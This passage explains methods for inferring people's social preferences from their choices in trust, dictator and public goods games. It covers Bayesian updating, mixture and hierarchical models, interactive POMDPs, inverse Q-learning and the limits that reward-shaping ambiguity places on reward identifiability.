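The three probabilities add up to 0.942, so the posterior for inequity aversion is 0.622/0.942, or 0.66. Inequity aversion is the only candidate that gives returning 5 the highest reward. A player with this reward function would still return nothing 38% of the time, because the reward for an equal split is only one unit higher than the reward for keeping everything.

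The same person now chooses between an outcome that gives each player 10 and one that gives them 9 and the other player 16, and they choose the second.

| Candidate | Value of (9, 16) | Value of (10, 10) | Probability of choosing (9, 16) | Posterior before | Posterior after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 9 | 10 | 0.378 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Altruist | 18.6 | 16 | 0.786 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Inequity-averse | 3.4 | 10 | 0.036 | 0.66 | 0.09 |

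The altruist gives up 1 unit to give the other player 6. The inequity-averse player loses 1 unit and ends up 7 behind, which lowers their reward by another 5.6. A single choice therefore reverses the conclusion. People do make choices like this. In two of Charness and Rabin's games, about half of the players chose 375 for themselves and 750 for the other player over 400 each.

If the experimenter had repeated the original game and the trustee had returned 5 again, the posterior for inequity aversion would have risen to 0.86. The two payoffs in that game always add up to 20, so the investor gains only what the trustee loses. As a result, an altruist with λ = 0.6 and a precision of 0.5 behaves the same as a selfish player with a precision of 0.2. The calculation could separate the altruist from the selfish candidate only because it assumed they had equal precision. A choice between (9, 16)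 and (10, 10) removes the ambiguity because the two options have different totals. The selfish player with a precision of 0.2 would choose (9, 16) in 45% of cases, compared with 79% for the altruist.

Researchers should therefore vary the payoffs as well as collect more choices. Stanley and colleagues drew each payoff at random from 1 to 5, giving 625 possible choices between two splits. Some of these are useless, such as a choice between (3, 3) and (3, 3), and others distinguish only some of the motives. In one of their experiments, participants watched programs with fixed preferences. The selfish, competitive and utilitarian programs all chose an option that gave them 4 more and the other player 2 more, but their choices differed when helping the other player lowered their own payoff.

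The posterior also depends on the list of candidates, because the probabilities always add up to 1 even if none of the candidates is right. The list above doesn't include repaying the investor's trust, so if a trustee returned 5 for that reason, the calculation would attribute the choice mostly to inequity aversion. Stanley and colleagues warn of the same problem in fitted formulas, where concern for the other player shows up as a dislike of inequality if there is no separate term for altruism.

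A model can infer a person's beliefs as well as their motives. Houlihan and colleagues studied a game show in which two contestants secretly choose to split or steal a prize. If both split, they share it; if only one steals, that contestant takes everything; if both steal, they get nothing. A contestant might split because they value fairness, care what the audience thinks, or expect the other to split. After one choice, the model updates its estimates of the weights on these motives and of the contestant's belief about the opponent together. Its conclusions were close to those of people who read about the same choices, but the study did not test whether the model or the people were right about the contestants.

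### Allowing for differences between people

Fitting one formula to everyone treats differences between people as error. If half of the trustees always return 5 and the other half always return nothing, the fitted "average" trustee looks like someone who has a weak preference and chooses inconsistently. When each person is fitted separately, a few careless choices can look like an unusual preference. Charness and Rabin did not try to fit people separately because they had little more than one observation per person for each parameter.

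A mixture model assumes that the population contains a small number of types, each with its own parameters. Nobody knows in advance who belongs to which type. For each person, the researcher calculates the probability of all their choices under each type, then averages these probabilities, weighting each by that type's share of the population. The fitting program adjusts the shares and the parameters together to make the whole data set as likely as possible. Afterwards, Bayes' rule gives each person's probability of belonging to each type, as in the worked example but with the estimated shares as the prior.

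Bruhin and colleagues used this method on 174 students in Zurich. In each of two sessions three months apart, the students made 117 choices between two splits of money. Thirty-nine were dictator games, and the other 78 added an earlier kind or unkind move by the other player. The model needed three types:

- Strong altruists, about 40% of the students, would pay 86 cents to give the other player a dollar when ahead and 19 cents when behind.
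- Moderate altruists, about 50%, would pay 15 cents when ahead and 7 cents when behind.
- The remaining 10% would pay 78 cents to take a dollar away from someone who had more than they did, and were otherwise close to selfish.

A single formula for all the students obscures the third group. It describes the average student, who is mildly altruistic, so it can explain paying to hurt a richer player only as a mistake. The mixture needs 12 preference parameters for the three types, compared with 640 for separate estimates of 160 individuals. The types predicted the students' behaviour in other games almost as well as the individual estimates.

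Bruhin and colleagues chose three types because models with two or four types classified people less clearly and produced types whose preferences changed between sessions. They did not find a purely selfish type, or a type that disliked both being ahead and being behind. The second type may be missing because the participants were students. Bruhin and colleagues cite a study by Kerschbamer and Müller of 3,500 people in Germany, about two thirds of whom disliked both. A mixture fitted to students is therefore a poor source of priors for the general public.

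In hierarchical models, each parameter can vary continuously from person to person. The models estimate the parameter's average and spread across the group and use that distribution as the prior for each individual. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) uses such a model for altruistic choices and explains that it pulls individual estimates part of the way towards the group average, which reduces overfitting (mistaking random variation for a real pattern).

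The more data there is on a person, the less the model pulls their estimate towards the group average. Suppose altruism weights in a group average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and one person's own choices suggest 0.8. If that estimate has a standard error of 0.3, the two sources of information count equally and the combined estimate is 0.5. If many more choices reduce the standard error to 0.1, the combined estimate is 0.74. This works well when the group forms a single cluster. If the group contains two distinct types, the model can pull people towards an average that fits neither type.

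### Formulas and neural networks

The straight-line formulas above assign weights to features of an outcome, namely the player's own payoff, the other player's payoff and the gap between them. A researcher studying a kitchen game could use other features, such as the number of soups each chef has delivered and the number of onions on the bridge. A neural reward is a neural network that takes in a description of the situation, rather than a list of chosen features, and produces a number. Training adjusts the network's many internal weights until the observed choices become probable.

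The network can represent preferences that nobody thought to write down, including preferences for particular combinations of circumstances, but it needs much more varied data. If the only outcomes in the data are (15, 5), (10, 10) and (5, 15), a sufficiently flexible network can give each of them whatever value best matches how often people chose it. Those choices don't determine the value it will give to (9, 16). A hand-written formula applies the same rule to every outcome, so it can use a few choices to make predictions about new outcomes, but those predictions will be wrong if the formula omits the real motive.

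Hand-written formulas are also easier to check. Anyone who knows that a trustee has β = 0.6 can work out what that trustee will do with 30 units, and can object if the answer seems absurd. To understand a neural reward, a researcher has to test it in many situations. A reward built from features falls in between. Each weight is easy to interpret, but the fitting program may still reward standing on the tile beside the bridge, as in the earlier example, if that feature is on the list.

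Another option is to search through many readable formulas. Stanley and colleagues compared 526, penalizing complexity, and chose one with seven parameters. According to the fitted formula, most people put positive weight on a stranger's payoff but weighted their own about nine times as heavily. They also disliked being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed. However, the two sets of weights do not measure quite the same thing, because the new formula has a separate term for altruism and Fehr and Schmidt's does not.

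*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) combines a hand-written social preference with a neural network to train simulated agents to cooperate. Formulas such as inequity aversion require each agent to know how well the others are doing. In a trust game everyone can see the money, but an agent outside a simulation usually cannot observe another agent's reward. Each agent therefore trains a network to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what happened next. It then applies the network to the other agents' observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in their place, and these estimates go into an ordinary formula for benevolence or inequity aversion.

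In the game Escape Room, some agents have to pull a lever and lose 1 point so that others can leave and earn 10. Agents without a social preference never learned to pull it. The best agents using estimated rewards did as well as agents who were told the true rewards. In Clean Up, agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. Five inequity-averse agents using estimated rewards divided the cleaning and the apples almost equally. The most productive agents told the true rewards collected more apples in total, but left the poorest agent with nothing.

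The method did worse in Commons Harvest, where agents have to leave enough apples for the supply to regrow and can fire a beam that reduces its target's reward by 50. This large penalty dominated what the networks learned, and the agents with true rewards collected more. Estimating another agent's reward from one's own also assumes that both value the same things. When Mohamed and colleagues made an apple worth twice as much to two of the five agents in Clean Up, the agents could no longer recover the others' true rewards, though their estimates still led to a more even division. The researchers choose the strength of the social preference themselves, so the method gives agents social preferences but does not infer anyone's α, β or λ from their behaviour.

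### Testing the method on simulated players

Before fitting real data, researchers can check whether their games and fitting method would give accurate parameter estimates. This check is called parameter recovery. They choose parameter values and simulate players with those values making the planned number of choices in the planned games. They then fit the simulated choices as if they were real and compare the estimates with the values they chose.

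A recovery test using only the trustee's decision would expose the problem in the worked example. Simulated altruists with high precision would make the same choices as selfish players with low precision, so the fitted parameters would not reliably distinguish them. The researcher could then add games with varying totals before paying any participants. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) ran this kind of test on its planned design, simulating four types of player, including free-riders, altruists and conditional cooperators with Charness and Rabin's preferences, and recovered the parameters.

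Researchers can also generate new games from parameters already fitted to real players, then test whether fitting those games recovers the parameters. *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction* (2017) did this for investors and trustees, and found that recovery depended on the partner. An investor who strongly dislikes risk gives the trustee no opportunity to reveal their preferences, so no fitting method can recover them.

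The usual score is the correlation between true and estimated values. Stanley and colleagues obtained 0.891 across 945 simulated pairs, each playing 24 rounds. They were estimating the simulated observers' initial belief about how altruistic other people are, in a model with only two preference weights. The result is therefore weak evidence of how accurately the seven-parameter formula measures people's own preferences.

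Estimates can also correlate highly with the true values and still be consistently wrong. If every estimate were twice the true value, the correlation would be perfect. *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* (2024), which fitted choices from surveys, also checks how often the true value falls inside the 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% probability of containing it according to the model.

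Simulated players normally follow the same formula that the researcher fits, so recovering their parameters accurately doesn't show that real people follow that formula. A tougher test is to simulate players with one formula and fit another. Bruhin and colleagues generated choices from a curved utility function and fitted their straight-line version to them. The estimates were only slightly biased unless the curve was strong. They also simulated purely selfish players and confirmed that their method would have found a selfish type, which makes it more credible that there was none among the Zurich students.

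## Fitting repeated games, where beliefs and planning also shape play

A selfish trustee returns nothing in a single trust game, but may earn the most over ten rounds with the same investor by returning money. Researchers who fit a reward function to repeated play can therefore misread a trustee's concern for later earnings as kindness.

Suppose an investor receives 20 units at the start of each of ten rounds and sends 10 to a trustee. The investor keeps sending 10 until a round ends with unequal payoffs, then sends nothing for the rest of the game. Each transfer becomes 30 units, so the trustee has to return 10 to leave both players with 20. A trustee who keeps all 30 in the first round earns nothing more. A trustee who returns 10 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last earns 210. For nine rounds, a selfish trustee who understands this investor therefore behaves the same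 as one who dislikes inequality. Fitting Fehr and Schmidt's formula to those rounds will give both trustees a β above 0.5.

The plan fails if the investor anticipates it. If both players are selfish and know it, the trustee will return nothing in round ten, so the investor will send nothing then. The trustee therefore has no reason to return anything in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real investors do send money. To explain this, a researcher has to model what the players believe about each other and how far ahead they look, as well as what they want.

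### A model of players who study each other

One model that does this is the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or interactive POMDP. "Partially observable" here means that players cannot see their partner's preferences. "Interactive" means that the partner is drawing conclusions about them too. *Computational Phenotyping of Two-Person Interactions Reveals Differential Neural Response to Depth-of-Thought* (Xiang, Ray and colleagues, 2012) fitted such a model to 195 pairs who played the ten-round game. *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2015) extended the model and fitted it to the same data.

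Each player has a fixed type, which is how much they dislike being ahead. The trust-game studies call this "guilt", and it corresponds to Fehr and Schmidt's β. Hula and colleagues allow three values, 0, 0.4 and 1, because values above 0.5 produce much the same play as 1, and values below 0.3 much the same play as 0. The model leaves out the dislike of being behind. Xiang and colleagues justify this by noting that most investors sent more than half their money and that trustees most often split the total evenly. To keep the calculations manageable, the model rounds every choice to one of five options. The investor sends 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20, and the trustee returns nothing, a sixth, a third, a half or two thirds of what they received.

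Players know their own type but not their partner's. They first consider all three types equally likely, then update this belief after every round. The table shows what an investor should conclude about the trustee's type after sending 10 and getting 10 back, if the trustee thinks only about the current round and follows the softmax rule with a precision of 1/3.

| Trustee's guilt | Value to the trustee of returning 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | Probability of returning 10 | Investor's belief under Bayes' rule | Investor's belief in the model |
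|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 22, 21, 20, 15, 10 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10, 15, 20, 15, 10 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

The last two columns differ because the model only approximates Bayes' rule. Each type starts with a score of 1, and the model adds the probability of each observed action under that type. The investor's belief in a type is that type's share of the total score. The modelled investor therefore learns slowly. After nine fair returns in a row, the investor would be only 63% sure of facing the fairest type, whereas an investor using Bayes' rule would be practically certain. If real people learn faster, the fitting program has to account for their choices through some other parameter.

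Players also differ in how deeply they reason about their partner. A level 0 investor tries to work out the trustee's type but assumes the trustee reacts only to the money at stake. A level 1 trustee realises that the investor is learning, and may return extra money early on to seem fairer than they are. A level 2 investor allows for this possibility. All players assume their partner reasons one level below them. Hula and colleagues proved that some of these levels make no difference in this game. A level 0 trustee does not expect to influence the investor, so has no reason to plan. A level 1 investor expects to meet such a trustee, and therefore plays just like a level 0 investor.

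The planning horizon is the number of future rounds a player considers. For each amount they could send or return, players add the reward they expect now to what they expect over that horizon. They average over the partner's possible types and replies, and revise their beliefs after each imagined reply. The softmax rule then turns these totals into probabilities. To fit a real player, the researcher repeats the calculation for every combination of type, level and horizon, and keeps the one that makes the player's ten choices most probable.

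The calculation takes a lot of computing because a round can go 21 ways, which gives about 17 trillion possible games. Hula and colleagues therefore sample possible futures. For each sample, the program draws a type for the partner according to the player's current belief, simulates the coming rounds, and records the reward. It takes more samples for the actions that have done best so far. With a horizon of two rounds, this was about 200 times faster than the earlier studies' exhaustive method, so the researchers could also try a horizon of seven.

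### What the first fits found

Xiang and colleagues assumed that every player considered only the current round and the next one. They classified 102 investors as level 0, 49 as level 1 and 44 as level 2. Level 0 investors made small transfers throughout. The other two groups started with large transfers and earned significantly more, and the level 2 investors cut their transfers towards the end, when they had less to gain from the trustee's goodwill. Brain scans gave the classification some support. In level 0 investors, activity in the striatum, a region involved in learning from rewards, varied with surprises about the trustee's repayment. In level 2 investors, it varied with the gap between what they sent and what they thought the trustee expected them to send.

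In 55 of the pairs, the trustee had been diagnosed with borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by unstable relationships. Their investors were estimated to reason less deeply than investors who played anonymous healthy trustees. This difference may come from the investors themselves rather than from playing a difficult partner. The investors in the healthy comparison group were students from Caltech and Baylor College of Medicine, whereas Xiang and colleagues had matched the other investors to their trustees' lower socio-economic status. Investors who played healthy trustees of similar status were also estimated to reason less deeply than the students.

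When Hula and colleagues reanalyzed these data, they found that the earlier model did not fit trustees significantly better than random choice. It fitted investors only because of a shortcut that stopped level 0 investors from learning. With lower precision and a variable planning horizon, their new model fitted both roles significantly better than chance, though it still gave a typical observed choice a probability of only about 0.31, compared with 0.20 for random choice.

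Their simulations show how much players' behaviour can differ from their preferences. A level 1 trustee with a guilt of 0.4 who plans seven rounds ahead begins by returning more than a fair share. A level 0 investor mistakes this trustee for the fairest type until near the end, and loses money as a result. If the same trustee plans only two rounds ahead, they start exploiting the investor too early and build much less trust. A level 2 investor understands this strategy, but one who plans only two rounds ahead is still deceived by a trustee who plans seven rounds ahead. So generous early returns may come from a fair trustee or one who plans far ahead, and low returns from a selfish trustee or one who plans only a few rounds ahead.

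Hula and colleagues then tested whether ten rounds are enough to recover the parameters, using 2,025 simulated games. They recovered guilt very reliably but tended to overestimate the trustees' depth of reasoning slightly. The worst errors were in the investor's horizon. When an investor with a horizon of seven played a trustee with a horizon of two, the fit often gave the investor a horizon of two as well. Looking further ahead doesn't help with such an erratic partner, so the far-sighted investor plays like a short-sighted one. This matters for their clinical finding that investors who played trustees with borderline personality disorder had shorter horizons. Those investors may have been able to plan as well as anyone else.

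### Adding risk and irritation

*A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction* covers 93 of these pairs, the 55 with a diagnosed trustee and 38 with a healthy trustee of similar background. The paper begins with two failures of the earlier model. The model's simulated investors sent about 30% more to the diagnosed trustees than real investors did and rarely broke off cooperation suddenly. One real investor sent nothing in rounds four and seven, each time after a poor return, but the model produced those drops in only 11% and 13.5% of its simulations.

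The researchers added social risk aversion and irritability to the model. Social risk aversion is a number between 0.4 and 1.8 that multiplies the money an investor keeps. At 1.5, a unit kept is worth as much as 1.5 units returned by the trustee. When a partner's action is worse than expected, an irritable player shifts partly towards choosing without planning, guilt or attention to what they have learned about the partner. A better-than-expected action shifts them back. Players can also differ in how aware they are that their partner could become irritated, and an aware trustee will try to repair the damage after a poor return. With both additions, the model produced the two drops to zero in 43% and 53% of simulations.

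The final model uses seven parameters to explain ten choices, which the researchers call uncomfortable. They tested the added parameters with likelihood-ratio tests, which favoured each addition, and with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with each parameter, so lower is better. They used a small-sample version of the BIC, which adds about 0.46 per parameter instead of the usual 2.3. The last column below applies the usual penalty to the likelihoods reported in the paper.

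| Model | Parameters | Typical probability of an observed choice (investors, trustees) | Small-sample BIC (investors, trustees) | Usual BIC (investors, trustees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 0.20, 0.20 | 32.2, 32.2 | 32.2, 32.2 |
| Guilt, depth and horizon | 3 | 0.27, 0.32 | 27.3, 24.1 | 32.8, 29.6 |
| With risk aversion and a variable precision | 5 | 0.38, 0.39 | 21.7, 21.4 | 30.9, 30.5 |
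| With irritation as well | 7 | 0.43, 0.47 | 20.1, 18.5 | 32.9, 31.3 |

Under the usual BIC penalty, the seven-parameter model is no better than random choice for investors, and the three-parameter model is best for trustees. That penalty is probably too large here, since each parameter can take only three to eight values and the BIC is an approximation for large samples. Still, the choice of penalty determines which model ranks best. The seven-parameter model also reproduces sudden breakdowns, which the earlier model could not, and this is better evidence for irritation.

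The fitted parameters suggest why cooperation broke down more often with the diagnosed trustees. More of them had a guilt of zero, were unaware that the investor might become irritated, or both. The paper calls such trustees "perilous", and they made up 60% of the diagnosed group and 29% of the healthy one. Once the researchers separated perilous trustees from the rest, they found no remaining difference between the diagnosed and healthy groups in average investments or returns. Fitting both parameters is useful because selfishness and a failure to foresee the partner's reaction are different problems that lead to the same low returns. However, the researchers defined the category after looking at the data and were still collecting new data to test it.

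### Trust in adolescence

*Self-reported childhood family adversity is linked to an attenuated gain of trust* (Reiter, Hula and colleagues, 2023) used the seven-parameter model to study how trust develops. In the study, 570 people aged 14 to 25 played as investors, then played again about a year and a half later. They believed the trustee was another participant, but it was a computer program that imitated healthy adults from earlier studies.

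Older participants sent more than younger ones, and individuals sent more the second time they played. Practice does not seem to explain this second increase, because 55 participants who also played after six months showed no significant change then. Of the seven parameters, only social risk aversion changed with age, and it fell. Trust grew less over time among participants who reported a harder family background, and their fitted irritability was higher. The effects were modest, and most participants reported little adversity.

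Reiter and colleagues also had participants choose between a guaranteed sum and a spin of a roulette wheel. Willingness to gamble did not change significantly with age, so the researchers suggest that the age-related change is specific to willingness to take risks with people.

Another possible explanation is that teenagers send less because they expect less from strangers, which would also explain why their gambling was no different. The model cannot easily test this. Its investors can start with different beliefs about how easily the trustee becomes irritated, but they all start with the same belief about how much the trustee cares about fairness. Suppose one investor expects to get back 30% of the tripled money and values kept and returned money equally, so each unit sent is worth 0.9 of a unit kept. Another expects 40% but has a risk aversion of 1.33, so each unit sent is worth 1.2 divided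 by 1.33, which is also 0.9. If neither feels guilt, they have the same reason to send money in the first round, so fitting the model may make a pessimistic investor look risk-averse.

Later rounds help somewhat to separate beliefs from preferences, because experience should correct a mistaken belief but not change a preference. But the age difference was already present in first-round transfers, before participants had learned anything about their partner. The result is solid evidence that trusting behaviour increases with age, but much weaker evidence that a preference changes.

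### Learning without social preferences

The interactive POMDP assumes that players think about each other's minds. A simpler account is that they repeat whatever has paid off. In Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, a player keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation. After each round, the player updates the entry for the action just taken:

new value = (1 − learning rate) × old value + learning rate × (payoff + discount × best value available next)

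The discount factor sets how much future payoffs count. If a trustee returns a third of the money and the investor sends more in the next round, the value of returning a third rises, even if the trustee doesn't care about the investor and has no theory of why the transfer grew. In simulations by Zheng and colleagues, Q-learners that gave weight to both past experience and future returns came to trust each other without any social preference. Cooperation in a long game is therefore not by itself evidence of altruism, though the simulations don't show that people learn this way.

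Simple reinforcement learning has so far been a poor account of play in the ten-round trust game. Xiang and colleagues fitted a reinforcement-learning model that included inequality aversion, and the best version learned nothing and chose at random. A Q-learner needs to try an action several times before its estimates of the action's value become informative, and ten rounds allow few repeats. Simple learning may do better in longer games, or as a description of habits people bring from ordinary life.

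### Players who seem to change their minds

Most of the models so far keep a player's preferences fixed, but in the irritability model, irritation can make a player care less about fairness. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also allow preferences to change between rounds. They analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in public goods games lasting 7, 10, 20 or 30 rounds. Earlier studies had sorted such players into types such as free riders and conditional cooperators, but left roughly 16% to 32% in residual groups with names like "confused" or "others".

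Their method starts by grouping players whose contributions follow a similar course. Suppose one player contributes 10 for three rounds and then nothing, while another contributes 10 for six rounds and then nothing. Compared round by round, the two series differ greatly in rounds four to six. Dynamic time warping lets one round in one series match several rounds in the other, so the two drops line up and the measured difference is zero. This helps when players in different groups react the same way to events that happen at different times. Hausladen and colleagues applied it to each player's contributions together with the average contribution of the rest of the group.

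In the ten-round games, they settled on six clusters: persistent free riders, steady cooperators, players who contributed even when others didn't, players who cooperated and then abruptly stopped, players whose contributions faded towards the end, and erratic players whose contributions went up and down throughout. The clusters overlap a good deal. They account for 29.5% of the variation between players, and 26.9% of players were on average closer to another cluster than to their own. The erratic cluster was one of the two least distinct.

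The next step is hierarchical inverse Q-learning. Inverse Q-learning assumes that a player acts roughly like a Q-learner and searches for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. The hierarchical version gives each player several reward functions, or "intentions", only one of which is active at a time. After each round, the player keeps the current intention or switches to another, with probabilities that the method estimates along with the rewards. Because the intentions are hidden, the method outputs a probability for each one in each round.

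Hausladen and colleagues chose two intentions, which they call cooperative and defective. Going from one intention to two brought the largest improvement in log-likelihood on held-out data (0.66). But it also raised the BIC by 75.2, which normally counts against the more complex model. The case for two intentions therefore depends on giving held-out log-likelihood more weight than BIC.

A cluster counted as "Switchers" if its players changed intention often and their intention in one round was a poor predictor of their intention in the next. Switchers made up 21.4% of participants, but this share depends heavily on the length of the game.

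| Rounds | Switchers | Share of players |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 456 | 41% |
| 10 | 123 | 34% |
| 20 | 49 | 10% |
| 30 | 0 | 0% |

Nearly three quarters of the Switchers played the seven-round games, which all come from one earlier study with groups of 10, 40 or 100 people. In groups this large, one person's contribution has almost no visible effect on the average. The 21.4% figure therefore reflects this mix of experiments and is not a reliable estimate of how common Switchers are in general.

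Switching could be a preference, a strategy or just a new description of erratic play. Hausladen and colleagues favour something like a strategy, in which players keep experimenting with both options. They suggest that players in longer games experiment less as they gain experience, which would explain the falling percentages. If so, the switching reflects players' uncertainty about what works, and what they value may not change.

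A player who chose a high or low contribution by tossing a coin each round would look much like a Switcher. Such a player would reverse the previous choice about half the time and ignore the group. Switchers changed intention with a probability of 39% to 48% per round, and their contributions correlated only weakly with those of their peers (0.14, against 0.41 for other players). A direct test would be to run the whole procedure on simulated players who choose at random and count how many it labels as Switchers.

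The rewards are also closer to a record of behaviour than to a preference. Each intention has a table of 25 values, one for each combination of five contribution levels and five levels of group contribution. The table does not refer to money, so it would stay the same if the experimenter doubled the return on the common pot, whereas a formula based on payoffs would give a new prediction. The researchers named the intentions afterwards, by looking at which one rose and fell with contributions.

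In the irritability model, players also change state, but the cause is a worse-than-expected action by the partner. The model therefore predicts when the change will happen, which makes it easier to prove wrong. In hierarchical inverse Q-learning, the probability of switching doesn't depend on what the partner has just done. For now, it is safest to treat the two intentions as a flexible and sometimes useful summary of how people play. They are not good evidence that a fifth of people have preferences that flip from round to round.

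### Separating what players want from what they expect

Announcing the last round removes the trustee's reason to invest in the relationship. Hula and colleagues report that many trustees still split the money evenly in round ten, which a selfish planner would not do. By contrast, the late cuts by level 2 investors suggest that part of their earlier generosity was strategic. The same pattern appears in public goods games, where Hausladen and colleagues cite groups that kept up substantial contributions until the second-to-last round and then stopped.

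A trustee who splits evenly in the last round may dislike inequality, but may also be repaying nine rounds of good treatment, or returning a third out of habit without thinking about the end. To separate these explanations, the experimenter can follow the long game with a single round against a new anonymous partner. A dislike of inequality should carry over to the new partner, but gratitude towards the old one would not. Habit might carry over too, so it helps to change the multiplier in that round, which changes the fair return but not the habitual one.

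The most direct way to check investors' beliefs is to ask them. Before each transfer, investors can state how much they expect to get back and earn a small bonus for accuracy. The researcher then uses the stated expectation in the model instead of the assumed one. If teenagers and adults with the same expectations still send different amounts, the difference is more likely to reflect preferences. However, asking may make people think harder than they otherwise would, and some may report a belief that justifies what they already plan to do. Researchers can also estimate the initial belief from choices, as Stanley and colleagues did, but that requires choices that beliefs and risk aversion would affect differently.

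When two participants play each other, each one's behaviour limits what the other's choices can reveal. Reiter and colleagues partly avoided this problem by giving every investor a trustee that followed the same program. An experimenter could also design the program to be more informative, for example by including one poor return early on to see whether the investor retaliates. *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction* proposes a computer opponent designed to make each choice as informative as possible.

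Whether to tell participants about the program depends on what the experimenter wants to measure. Participants who think they are playing a person may act on altruism, fairness or spite, but the experimenter has to deceive them. Participants who know that they are playing a program, and that nobody receives its winnings, have no one to be kind to, but they can still plan, learn and make mistakes. If trustees return as much to such a program as to a person, their returns are probably not a sign of altruism.

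## Checking whether behaviour determines the reward

More data reduces the errors that come from careless choices and small samples, but it can't always determine which reward function a player has. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited observations of the player's behaviour would leave only one possibility. Often many would remain, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call such a reward partially identifiable. For each source of data and each use of a reward, they work out which changes to the reward function would make no difference, and they compare the sources and uses on that basis. A researcher can accept ambiguity that doesn't affect the intended use.

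The theory mostly concerns a single player, for whom a partner's behaviour is part of the dynamics. It usually assumes the softmax rule, because players who always choose optimally reveal even less about their reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a reward that is the same everywhere makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with anything an optimal player does. A softmax player with that reward would choose every action with equal probability, so data showing that the player favours some actions could rule it out.

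Cao and colleagues show that behaviour supplies too little information to determine the reward, even for softmax players. A task with n states and k actions has n × k rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so they provide only k − 1 independent numbers per state, which leaves n numbers undetermined. For one chef in the simulated kitchen, with 3,420 states and five actions, there are 17,100 rewards to find but only 13,680 independent numbers.

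### Rewards that behaviour cannot separate

The best-known source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which changes a reward r into

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, and the potential φ can assign any number to each state. The player gains γφ(s′) on entering a state and loses φ(s′) on leaving it one step later. That loss is discounted by γ, so it cancels the gain. Over a long sequence of states, only −φ of the starting state remains. This amount is the same for every plan that starts there, so the player has no reason to change plans.

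Suppose a player with a discount factor of 0.9 chooses between two buttons. "Give" leads to a state where the partner has a resource, and "Keep" leads to a state where the partner does not. The round then ends.

Under the outcome reward, the player receives 1 on arriving in the state where the partner has the resource, and nothing otherwise. Arrival comes one step after the press, so pressing "Give" is worth 0.9 and pressing "Keep" is worth 0. Under the button reward, the player receives 0.9 for pressing "Give" and nothing for the outcome, so the two buttons are again worth 0.9 and 0. With a precision of 1, both rewards predict that the player will press "Give" 71% of the time, so observing more rounds can't show which reward the player has.

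The button reward is the outcome reward with potential shaping. The potential is 1 in the state where the partner has the resource and 0 elsewhere. Shaping adds 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 to pressing "Give" and subtracts 1 on arrival, which cancels the original reward there. Mixtures of the two rewards also fit the behaviour, such as 0.5 for the outcome and 0.45 for the button.

Now suppose the experimenter swaps what the buttons do but leaves the labels alone.

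| Reward | Presses "Give" before the swap | Presses "Give" after the swap | Partner gets the resource after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the outcome | 71% | 29% | 71% |
| 0.9 for the button | 71% | 71% | 29% |
| 0.5 for the outcome, 0.45 for the button | 71% | 50% | 50% |

A player with the outcome reward still helps the partner, but one with the button reward presses the old button and usually leaves the partner with nothing.

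This is consistent with a result that Cao and colleagues cite from Ng and colleagues (1999), who proved that potential shaping preserves the best behaviour under any dynamics, because their proof applies to rewards that depend on the next state. With such a reward, the extra 0.9 is given for moving into the state where the partner has the resource, whichever button causes the move, even after the swap. But researchers often fit a reward r(s, a) that depends only on the state and the action. The 0.9 then stays with the "Give" button after the swap, because that button always led to the same state before it.

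### What memorisation means

The same reasoning gives an exact definition of memorisation. Cao and colleagues prove that, under fixed dynamics, every reward r(s, a) that explains a softmax player's behaviour has the form

learned reward(s, a) = true reward(s, a) + γ × (average φ(s′) under the old dynamics) − φ(s)

for some potential φ. If the dynamics change, the harmless version of the added term would use the average under the new dynamics. The learned reward still contains the old one. The difference is

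γ × (average φ(s′) under the old dynamics − average φ(s′) under the new dynamics)

The leftover term is a bonus or penalty for each action, based on where the action used to lead. A learned reward encodes the old dynamics if this term changes behaviour under the new ones. After the swap, the term in the button reward is a bonus of 0.9 for "Give" and a penalty of 0.9 for "Keep". The true values are 0 for "Give" and 0.9 for "Keep", so adding the term reverses them.

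Memorisation can also produce a reward table with no information about unvisited states. If no chef in the data walked to the far corner of the kitchen, any numbers for that corner fit the data equally well. The fitting program may leave them at zero or at their random starting values. When a new layout puts the onions there, the chef's behaviour will depend on those arbitrary numbers.

Mistaking one motive for another is not memorisation, because the predictions will still respond when the payoffs change, even if they are wrong.

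The button reward could also be correct. Some people may enjoy the act of giving, or like to see themselves choose the button marked "Give", whatever happens next. For such a person, the outcome reward would fit before the swap and fail afterwards. The original data can't show which kind of person the player is, so calling a reward memorised requires either evidence from changed dynamics or an assumption about what people can care about.

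### Watching the player under different rules

The experimenter can remove the ambiguity by observing the player both before and after the swap. If x is the reward for the outcome and y is the reward for pressing "Give", the original choices show that 0.9x + y = 0.9. After the swap, the choices show that "Keep" is worth 0.9 more than "Give", so 0.9x − y = 0.9. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0.

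In principle, changing the discount factor could also distinguish the outcome reward from the button reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, the outcome reward would make "Give" worth 0.5, and the player would press it 62% of the time. The button reward would still predict 71%. Experimenters cannot set how much people discount the future, but they can get a similar effect by sometimes ending a round before the outcome arrives.

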